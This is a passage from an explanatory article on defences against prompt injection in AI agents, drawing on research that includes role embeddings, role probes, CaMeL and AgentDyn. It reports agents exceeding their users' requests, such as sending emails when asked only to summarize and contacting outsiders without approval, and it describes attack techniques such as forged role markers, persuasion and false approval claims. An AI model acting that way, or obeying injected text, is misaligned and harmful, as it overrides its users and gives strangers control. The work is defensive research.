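Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning*, object that a role vector shifts every token in a role by the same amount, whatever the token means in context. Their method also computes a summary of each segment from that segment alone, so an injection in a tool result can't alter the summary of the user's request. A later step lets the segments interact. They report better resistance both to known injections and to a new kind, in which text in a tool result makes the user's task look finished. Against models without their defence,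 the new attack succeeded 91.4% of the time on GPT-4o and 99.4% on o3-mini. It succeeded more often on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 (85.6%) than on the 8-billion-parameter version (60.5%).

### Rotating the data

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) marks outside data by rotating its token vectors instead of adding to them. It splits each vector into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The token vector (0.2, 0.7) from the earlier example stays the same in an instruction but becomes (−0.7, 0.2) in a web page. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters to learn, but the model needs fine-tuning to use the difference.

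The study tested six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters after ordinary instruction training, with no injections in the training data. The standard models already had delimiter tokens and a prompt explaining which parts were data. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over the six models, for two sets of indirect injections, BIPIA and StruQ.

| Test | Delimiters and prompt | Segment embeddings | Rotation |
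|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, in-domain | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, out-of-domain | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |

Segment embeddings gave little or no benefit here, although they had clearly helped in Wu and colleagues' tests with clean training. The benefit evidently depends on the model and the details of training. The effect of rotation also varied widely between models, which is not visible in the averages. The success rate of in-domain StruQ attacks fell from 47.0% to 8.1% on Qwen3 8B and from 33.4% to 9.6% on Mistral 7B, but only from 43.3% to 41.3% on Llama 3.1 8B.

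Zverev and colleagues trained a probe at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B to tell instruction tokens from data tokens, and the results suggest why rotation might work better than adding segment embeddings. With either method, the probe was perfectly accurate on the input vectors. In later layers, its accuracy fell to about the standard model's level with segment embeddings but remained the highest of all with rotation.

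They also tested whether the rotation itself caused the improvement. In 1,000 prompts with an instruction hidden in the data, they replaced the hidden instruction's rotated vectors with the unrotated ones used for real instructions. The model then followed the hidden instructions almost twice as often. This is stronger evidence than a probe score because only the role signal changed. The signal wasn't decisive, though, since the model sometimes followed the hidden instruction even with the rotation in place.

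ASIDE requires the software to identify in advance which text is data. An email program can do this for incoming messages, but a general chatbot can't do it reliably when a user pastes a stranger's email into a request. Zverev and colleagues left that case to future work and tested only single exchanges.

### Repeating the label at every layer

If later layers lose track of the role, the software can supply it again. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, add a role vector at each layer:

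new activations at layer j = activations at layer j + role vector for layer j.

Each layer learns its own set of role vectors. For Llama-3.1-8B with three privilege levels, this takes 33 × 3 × 4,096 parameters, or about 0.4 million, 0.005% of the model's total.

They first tried four fixed attacks, which almost never succeeded against any of the defences. These attacks were a weak test, because they succeeded at most 3.8% of the time even against models with no defence. A stronger attack, which used the model's gradients to optimise the injected text, showed differences between the defences. The table gives its success rates. Without a defence, it succeeded 77.5% of the time on Llama-3.2-3B and 99.5% on the other two models.

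| Model | Training against injections | Delimiters | Segment embeddings | Role vectors at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Correct answers only | 38.0% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correct answers only | 88.0% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Correct answers only | 77.0% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Pairs of good and bad answers | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pairs of good and bad answers | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
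| Llama-3.1-8B | Pairs of good and bad answers | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

Repeating the label at every layer gave the lowest rate in all six cases. It improved on the better of the other two methods by a factor of 1.4 (Llama-3.1-8B with paired answers) to 9.3. Segment embeddings, which put the label on every input token, did better than delimiters on the two larger models but worse on the smallest. Training on paired answers generally gave lower rates, even though the attack ran for four times as many steps against those models.

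In Qwen, the wording of the input can outweigh the role label. Qwen's activations are much larger than Llama's, so role vectors of the usual starting size barely changed them. Kariyappa and Suh made the starting vectors five times larger, both for their own method and for segment embeddings, and resistance to attacks improved. They don't guarantee that the model will follow the label on any particular input. They tested only single exchanges in which the attacker wanted the model to produce a set phrase, which are easier to defend than an agent that reads dozens of pages and calls tools.

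### Gaps and streams

The role label can also be encoded in position numbers, which the serving software assigns and outside text can't change. Wang and colleagues had found that their model treated whatever came first as privileged, so they put a gap of d between the position numbers of the two roles. If the last system token has position k, the first user token has position k + 1 + d instead of k + 1, and tokens within each message keep their normal order. They chose d by validation, which gave 512 for Llama and 256 for Gemma.

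The table gives the share of correct responses to attacks after training on their first set of harmless examples.

| Attack set | Llama, no gap | Llama, gap | Gemma, no gap | Gemma, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 90% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Gandalf Ignore | 86% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| TensorTrust extraction | 33% | 62% | 70% | 92% |
| TensorTrust hijacking | 33% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

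The gap helped most against attempts to extract the system message and did little against hijacking on Llama. It also made both models less sensitive to extra sentences at the start of the system message. Llama's accuracy on ordinary password checks fell by at most 2 points. But the experiment had only two roles in a fixed order. In an agent's conversation, the roles alternate many times, and a gap can mark a boundary without showing which role comes next.

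Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, replace the single sequence with a separate stream for each role. At each step, the model reads the next token of every input stream and writes one token to every output stream, with blanks where a stream has no content. Each stream has its own position numbers, starting from zero, and its own learned vector, which the model adds to every token in that stream, as in segment embeddings. They mainly wanted to increase speed, since such a model can start answering before the user has finished.

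The security test used two base models, each trained on the same examples in the ordinary format and in streams, without any injections. With streams, the success rate of in-domain StruQ attacks fell from 76.0% to 42.2% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 80.7% to 41.9% on Qwen3-4B. The success rate of Gandalf attacks, which try to extract a secret, stayed above 95% for both models. The test had streams for the system, the user and the reply, and the attacks arrived in the user stream, so it didn't measure what a separate stream for tool output would add. The models were small and were trained on little data by current standards.

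The streams label the text but don't isolate it, because each token can attend to earlier tokens in every stream. Su and colleagues suggest that future versions could restrict this, for example by allowing attention in only one direction between certain streams. Unlike a role vector, such a restriction would be binding, because text can't influence a stream that has no access to it, directly or through other streams. But a model has to read a web page to summarize it, so the restriction can't block all access to the page.

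### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

Most of these results come from fixed attacks, but real attackers can adapt to a defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues report that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Kariyappa and Suh's optimised attack also succeeded where their fixed attacks had failed.

Forging role markers is an obvious way for an attacker to adapt, but Edelman and colleagues note that the studies of segment embeddings, position gaps and separate streams didn't test it. These methods should help in principle, because the true label no longer depends on the text. But a forged marker could still outweigh a role vector, just as misleading wording can.

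### Checking the inferred role against the declared one

The server can check whether the model has followed the role label, instead of trying to make it do so. The server assembles the input, so it always has the true role of every token. If it can also read the role the model inferred, it can block any tool result that the model treats as a user's message. Like Chrome's check on private documents, this check can only withhold access, so a mistake can't give outside text any authority.

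Edelman and colleagues built such a detector for Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B. They started from the role probes of Ye and colleagues and made two changes. They trained on whole conversations instead of single messages, and they used random tokens instead of neutral passages:

1. A program generated a plausible order of turns, with tool calls always followed by tool results. Message lengths varied around a median of 40 tokens.
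2. It filled each message with tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, leaving out reserved tokens, and added the model's real role markers.
3. The researchers ran about 87,000 of these conversations through the model and saved the activations from all layers.
4. They trained a linear probe to separate tokens in tool results from tokens in user and assistant messages.

Random tokens have no style that suggests a particular speaker, so a probe trained on them can learn only how the real markers and the structure of a conversation affect the activations. An injection that imitates a user pushes the activations towards the pattern that the probe associates with a real user's message. A tool result's score is the highest score of any token in it, so an attacker can't hide an injection by surrounding it with harmless text, as they could if the detector used the average.

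The test included only injections that had hijacked the model at least once in eight attempts. There were 3,909 of these for Gemma and 6,743 for Qwen, ranging from imitations of a user's wording to complete imitations of the chat format. The clean cases were 2,156 agent runs and conversations. On both models, the probes could detect more than 99% of the injections with no false alarms.

A company would have to choose the alarm threshold in advance, whereas this figure comes from comparing all possible thresholds on the test data. Even with no false alarms in 2,156 cases, the true rate could be as high as about 0.14%, assuming the cases are independent and typical of real use. At that rate, an agent that reads 10,000 documents a day would raise about 14 false alarms daily. Saved chats and forum threads would be a particularly hard test, because they legitimately contain text that reads like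 a user's.

Edelman and colleagues compared their detector with three alternatives, all of them linear probes:

- Role probes that followed the earlier method of Ye and colleagues performed significantly worse, even though the researchers chose the best of more than 100 versions for each model.
- Probes that had learned to separate clean text from a mixture of injections, including ones with imitation markers, also performed worse than the new role probes.
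- Probes that had learned only from injections without imitation markers did worse still.

The training data for the new role probes contained no injections or even coherent sentences. The probes still outperformed detectors trained on similar attacks, which suggests that they respond to role confusion itself. A new attack that works by impersonating the user can't avoid causing that confusion.

A detector that compares inferred and declared roles can't, by design, catch an injection that doesn't impersonate anyone. If the model correctly treats a web page as tool output and follows its instructions anyway, the two roles agree and the detector flags nothing. It also can't help when a user pastes a stranger's text into a message. Edelman and colleagues didn't test attacks optimised against the probes themselves, the kind of adaptive attack that defeated earlier defences.

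According to Edelman and colleagues, Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, describes linear probes that detect and flag injected instructions. Such a detector looks for signs of an attack, so it might catch an injection that impersonates nobody, but it depends more on which attacks it was trained on. The two kinds of detector could complement each other.

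### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, doesn't require the model to identify roles correctly. It develops an earlier proposal by Willison to use two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the system, explains how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to send an invoice to the accountant whose address is on a company's website:

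1. The planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the page, extracts the address and sends the invoice there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. Only the interpreter can call tools.
3. A second model, with no access to tools, reads the web page and returns the address.
4. The interpreter records where the address came from and who may read it. Before sending the email, it checks these records against a policy and allows or denies the call.

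An injection on the page can't add a step, because the planning model wrote the program without the page in its input. Even if the second model treats the injection as a command from the user, it can only return a different value. This could still be harmful, since the value might be the attacker's address. Willison's proposal alone doesn't prevent this, but CaMeL's records and policies are meant to. For example, a policy could forbid the agent from sending private files to an address that came from a website.

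Of the defences here, this is the closest to nosniff. Each value carries a label, which program code enforces regardless of how the text sounds. But the policy in the example restricts values by their source, whether or not they are harmful, so it would also stop the invoice from reaching an honest accountant unless the user approved the exception.

Two later papers summarize CaMeL's results on AgentDojo. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all injections while completing a comparable share of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) says that it was substantially more secure than three simple defences (spotlighting, limiting the agent's tools, and a prompt-based method called sandwiching), with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. The paper predicts that this loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

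The drawbacks probably depend heavily on the task. CaMeL suits requests whose steps are clear before the agent reads anything. A request to follow the instructions in a colleague's email is much harder to handle, because the plan depends on text that isn't supposed to influence it. CaMeL also checks policies only while the program runs, so it may discover a forbidden step halfway through. *CaMeLoT* adds a way to verify plans before they run.

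CaMeL protects the agent's actions but not the accuracy of its reports. An injected page can still make the second model return a false summary, which the user may believe and act on. The system also trusts the user's entire request, including any stranger's email the user pasted into it.

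## What separates a browser's guess from a model's

CaMeL enforces its labels with program code outside the model, because nobody can guarantee that the model will follow them. A browser is already ordinary program code, so it doesn't need outside enforcement. Security writers have compared prompt injection with older faults in telephone networks and databases, and their arguments explain much of this difference. They don't discuss content sniffing, so applying their arguments to it is an inference.

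### One network for every role

Once a browser has chosen the image decoder over the page engine, a script in the picture's comment field does nothing, because the decoder can't run scripts. A malformed image can still exploit a bug in the decoder, but that is a separate fault that developers can fix. In a language model, however, the same layers process both the user's request and the web page, and their output determines which tool the agent calls next.

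David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, draws a similar contrast with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from December 2025. David C writes that a database engine carries out instructions but only stores data, and that developers can enforce this separation. In a parameterised query, the developer writes a command with blanks and supplies a visitor's text separately, so the engine can never run the text as a command. A model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C argues that training a model to prefer instructions, or marking which text is data, adds a distinction that the technology doesn't have, and therefore calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them.

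Training has taught models some distinction between instructions and data, so the claim that they make none goes too far. Role probes can identify the declared role of neutral text from a model's activations, and reserved tokens can raise attack success by up to 66 points when the visible text stays the same. David C's point about enforcement is better supported, because nothing in an ordinary model stops text it has identified as data from influencing its next action.

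Removing that influence would also defeat the purpose of the model. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) argues that these models are powerful precisely because data changes how they behave. For example, an agent booking the cheapest flight has to choose based on the prices on a web page. A component that could only display the page would be safe, but it couldn't choose a flight.

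The two failures have similar consequences, since a misread file gains the abilities of the page engine and a misread passage gains the influence of a more trusted role. But a browser normally decides a file's type once, and the component it chooses then handles the whole file. A model produces its reply one token at a time, and each new token depends on the whole input, so a web page that had no effect on an agent's first action can still affect its tenth.

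### Labels inside the stream

In the 1960s, people could make free calls by playing a 2,600 Hz tone into an AT&T pay phone, as Schneier on Security recounts. A toy whistle from a cereal box produced the right note. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, uses the term in-band signalling for networks that mix control signals with the content they carry. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but the weakness remained until the 1980s, when a new standard, Signaling System 7, moved the commands to a separate channel and whistling into the phone stopped working.

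Role markers are in-band signals, whereas a Content-Type header is closer to a separate channel, although it travels over the same connection as the file, just ahead of it. If a server copies a visitor's text into a header without removing line breaks, the visitor may be able to add a header of their own. Forging a reserved token exploits a similar mistake in the software that assembles a model's input. Both kinds of software have to clean untrusted text before combining it with the labels.

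After receiving a response, a browser splits the header from the file and stores the declared type as a separate value, which nothing in the file can change. A model, however, receives its role markers as tokens in the same sequence as the rest of its input. If the tokenizer works correctly, reserved tokens stop outside text from forging the markers, but the network can still give more weight to the text's wording than to the markers.

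The telephone companies could separate the channels because a switch doesn't need to understand the conversation. An agent has to understand the web page, so the page's content must reach the network that chooses the agent's actions, whichever channel carries it. A 2024 post on Schneier on Security predicted that a researcher would someday find a way to separate the two paths. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, published there in January 2026, is less confident, saying that nobody knows whether a model can be immune while trusted commands and untrusted inputs share a channel, or how much of the problem comes from training. The essay also calls prompt injection unsolvable, a stronger claim than that uncertainty supports.

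### A published procedure and a learned one

In 2009, Reschke asked on a W3C mailing list whether the draft sniffing algorithm could turn a file labelled as plain text into HTML. Thompson (2009) recalled that W3C's technical architecture group had worked through the draft carefully and concluded that it ruled out this kind of privilege escalation. Thompson promised to check again. The group could check this by reading the draft, because it set out the whole procedure in tables and numbered steps.

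Nobody can check a model's role inference this way. OpenAI publishes detailed rules for how its models should behave, but the rules don't explain how the models produce that behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the rules an interface, not an implementation, and says they avoid details such as token formats and training recipes. It acknowledges that the company's models don't yet follow the rules fully, partly because a model can generalize from its training in ways developers didn't intend.

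Internet Explorer's content-sniffing algorithm was secret until researchers recovered it from the compiled program. They were looking for a single function that returned a single content type. Ye and colleagues describe role confusion as a structural failure rather than a decision the model makes, so a language model may have no comparable function to find.

The editing experiments in *Readable Before Actionable* also suggest that no single location controls the outcome. On Qwen-2.5-7B, an edit at layer 20, just before the agent's next action, reduced attack success from 84.4% to 31.3%. An edit in one position at layer 24 left it at 54.2% overall and 84.1% in runs of three or more steps. Editing the whole tool output at layer 24 reduced the overall rate to 32.3%. The edits also worked poorly across sources. One that reduced attack success on controlled tool outputs from 85.2% to 15.4% had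 little effect on attacks through Slack messages or stored memories. These tests measured attack success, not the role the model inferred, so they offer only indirect evidence about where a model infers roles.

A site can turn off sniffing for its own files with one header, and a browser company can replace the algorithm in an update. Developers can retrain a model, and Edelman and colleagues changed which cues one model relied on. But developers can't read the new rule in the model's weights, so they have to test for it.

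A browser's algorithm returns one type from a fixed list, while a model's role scores vary by degree. Ye and colleagues, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026), call roles "human-controlled switches in an otherwise continuous system". They warn that innocent-looking text could shift a model's state slightly without resembling a command.

### Authority depends on the request

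The format of an ordinary GIF doesn't depend on what the visitor wants to do with it, but the authority of a sentence in a language model's input can depend entirely on what the user wants. Context does have some influence on how browsers read a file, because when a page requests an image, the browser checks only for image signatures. Some files, called polyglots, are also valid in two formats.

*Readable Before Actionable* uses the example "Calculate 24 plus 76." If the user puts "Execute this request" in front of it, the model should answer 100. If the user puts "Summarize this note" there, the model should say that the note is a request for a sum. Both versions are user messages with the same role marker, so the marker can't determine which response is right.

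The same thing happens with outside text. Suppose a user asks an agent to follow a setup guide that includes steps to install a package and restart the server. The guide is tool output and has no authority of its own, but the user's request gives it some. If the user had asked whether the guide was up to date, the agent would only have reason to check those steps. Even a request to follow the guide doesn't plausibly cover a step like uploading the user's passwords.

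Developers of coding agents already give files different roles according to their purpose. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes how Claude Code and Codex CLI put a project's instruction file in a user message, while the project's code arrives as tool output when the agent opens it. These files may all come from the same project and the same people. The instruction file has more authority because the agent's developers decided in advance that it is there to give instructions, not because of its file type.

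In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) measured how well models respect the scope of a request. They wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that were identical except for one clause. In one version, the clause claimed some authority, such as a company policy that allowed the assistant to reply, and in the other it didn't. They gave each email to an assistant that could send email, once with each of two kinds of user request. One kind asked only for a reading task, such as a summary, so the assistant should have sent nothing. The other asked it to reply. The table shows how often the assistant sent an email.

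| Model | Reading only, neutral email | Reading only, email claims authority | Replies requested, neutral email | Replies requested, email claims authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign-70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The claim of authority made little difference. Both models often sent email when the user had asked them only to read, which was the larger problem. SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection, did so more often. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that its training either taught it to resist familiar injection patterns or was based on the assumption that outside text should never lead to action. That assumption would have conflicted with the system message, which allowed action when appropriate. Their study didn't use role probes, so it's unclear whether the models misread who was asking or identified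 the sender correctly and replied anyway.

The emails alone aren't enough to decide whether to reply, because that depends on the user's request. Two classifiers built to detect injections scored 0.43 and 0.59 at separating the two versions, where 0.5 is chance.

### What a binding label would block

A model that ignored every instruction in tool output would resist many injections, but it also couldn't follow a setup guide. *RAISED* (2026) gives the example of a website that asks the agent to enter a code sent to the user's inbox. An agent that ignores this instruction can't finish the task, and the paper counts ignoring all such instructions as a failure in its own right.

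In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to measure this drawback. Each of its 60 tasks involves shopping, software projects or everyday errands, and includes at least one helpful third-party instruction that the agent needs. They told the agents to finish each task without asking the user for confirmation. The table gives results for GPT-4o.

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed with no attack | Attack success rate |
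|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspected injections | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI | Filters out suspected injections | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Progent | Restricts tools by a policy that it updates | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Plans first, then checks departures from the plan | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | Runs a program written before reading outside text | 0.0% | 0.0% |

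CaMeL scored zero on both attack success and task completion because its agent can't depart from its program, and every task here requires the agent to change its plan after reading something. The filters failed because they couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones.

The benchmark is small, and its designers chose tasks that expose this weakness, so the figures don't show how much a defence would reduce performance in ordinary use. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo require this kind of replanning. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Progent reduced task completion on AgentDojo by at most 7 percentage points, although CaMeL still had the largest loss on four of the five models tested.

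A binding label could also be narrower than these defences, preventing outside text from gaining authority by itself but letting the user grant it some. Li and colleagues point out that the same instruction may deserve trust in a shop's official checkout page and none in a customer review. A single "tool output" label covers both, so a workable system would need finer labels and a record of what the user has delegated.

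### Applying the rule against guessing upwards

Under the browsers' privilege rule, a guess can't give a file more privilege than its declared type allows. A similar rule would forbid a model from treating a passage as coming from a higher-ranked role than the declared one. The model couldn't treat a sentence on a web page as the user's request, or a user's message as the developer's instructions.

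The model could still guess downwards. If a user pastes in a stranger's email, the model could treat the email as data even though the whole message has the user role. OpenAI's first Model Spec, as quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, required this by default for quoted text in any message. A wrong guess in this direction might make the model ignore something the user meant as an instruction, but it wouldn't give a stranger any authority over the model.

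Roles are harder to rank than file types. OpenAI's official ranking puts the assistant's own messages at the bottom, along with tool output. A model that mistakes a web page for its own earlier text therefore gives the page no higher rank, yet forged reasoning was one of the most effective attacks on models from 2025. The rule would have to rank roles by how much they actually influence the model, which may differ between models.

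Software would also have to enforce the rule. A browser can compare the declared type with its guess in a few lines of code. A model's server has the declared role but has to estimate the role the model inferred, for example with the role probes that Edelman and colleagues used as detectors. Any errors in the probes' estimates would lead to errors in enforcement.

Delegation requires an exception. When an agent follows a setup guide at the user's request, the guide gains influence because the user decided it should, not because the agent guessed that it had more authority. Similarly, a web page can name a script on another company's server, and the browser runs it with the page's authority. The page's author makes this choice in code with a precise meaning, whereas users delegate in ordinary language and rarely say where the permission ends.

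Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested how models handle these unstated limits. In 300 scenarios, the user let the agent handle one kind of request from a particular person, who then asked for something outside that scope. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these requests, Gemini 3 Pro 32.2% and GPT-5.4 36.2%. After the models had seen between one and ten legitimate requests, the rates fell to 7.0%, 24.2% and 24.5%. The examples evidently helped the models infer the scope, but an attacker who could shape those early exchanges might lead the models to infer a wider one.

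David C recommends a stricter rule, taken from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, the model's privileges drop to that party's level. An agent that reads email from strangers would have no access to tools that a stranger shouldn't control. This rule doesn't depend on role recognition, since it limits the whole agent instead of one passage. But it would forbid some ordinary work. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill whose amount and payee are in a file. Under the rule, an agent that had read an outsider's bill could at most prepare the payment for the user to approve.

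### Attacks that impersonate nobody

A model that identified every role correctly could still pay the wrong person. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe an email that asks for a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. The statement about approval is not a command, and it isn't presented as coming from the user. The agent should process the refund if the statement is true, but would be helping with a fraud if it is false. Correctly identifying who sent the email doesn't establish whether the department head approved the refund.

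Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed more often when the user leaves more to outside text. They sorted AgentDojo's tasks into requests that specify everything, requests that leave details such as the payee to a file, and requests that leave the action itself open, such as doing everything on an online to-do list. With no defence, a standard attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 43.3% of the time when the request specified everything, 63.9% when it left details to a file, and 87.5% when it left the action open. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 36.2%, 54.6% and 83.3%.

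Adaptive attacks succeeded between 46% and 54% of the time against three filters that look for instructions, tested on GPT-4o-mini for requests with an open action. Ma and colleagues explain that with such requests an injection can take the form of ordinary data, such as a malicious entry on a to-do list that looks like all the others. Three defences that restrict the agent's actions kept attack success at 11% or less for every group. Two of them often allowed only tools that read information, which also rules out much of what a user might have put on the list.

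Persuasion can work without a false identity too. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian instructed an automated attacker to use only arguments, such as that inaction by the assistant would cause harm. The attacker got GPT-5.2 to send an unauthorized email in 79.0% of cases but rarely succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The GPT-5.2 figure is too high as a measure of argument alone, because in some of its successful emails the attacker broke its instructions and claimed that the user had agreed.

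Sometimes no attacker is needed. In another test, a colleague's email asked the agent to do a task it was allowed to do and also to contact someone outside the company, which the user hadn't approved. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user said that outside communication needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

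Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no policy can eliminate these errors when the agent can't check a claim. If a true approval and a false one look identical to the agent, it must carry out the request with the same probability p in both cases. It then carries out the fraud with probability p and blocks the honest request with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates add up to 100%. They don't prove that such identical-looking cases always exist, because that depends on what the agent can verify.

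The best policy then depends on costs. If a share q of the unverifiable requests is fraudulent, a fraudulent payment costs A and blocking an honest one costs B, the expected cost per request is

qAp + (1 − q)B(1 − p).

This is a straight line in p, so the lowest cost comes from always paying or never paying, unless the two cost the same. Paying is cheaper when qA is less than (1 − q)B. As an invented example, suppose one request in 1,000 is fraudulent. If a fraudulent payment costs 100 times as much as blocking an honest one, qA is 0.1B and (1 − q)B is 0.999B, so the agent should pay. If it costs 10,000 times as much, qA rises to 10B, and the agent should refuse. Better role recognition doesn't change this calculation, because the agent already knows who sent both requests.

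Browsers have a similar limit. Suppose a website copies visitors' comments into its pages without checking them, and one comment contains a script. The server correctly labels the page as HTML and sends nosniff, and the browser correctly runs the script. Neither rule for safer sniffing was meant to prevent this.

Web developers can fix the comment by escaping it, so the browser displays the script as text instead of running it. A false approval can't be made harmless this way, because the agent needs the information to decide. The available remedies check the claim itself, for example by verifying a digital signature, asking the user or searching the company's records. As Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out, each check covers only some claims. An attacker can choose a claim that none of them covers.
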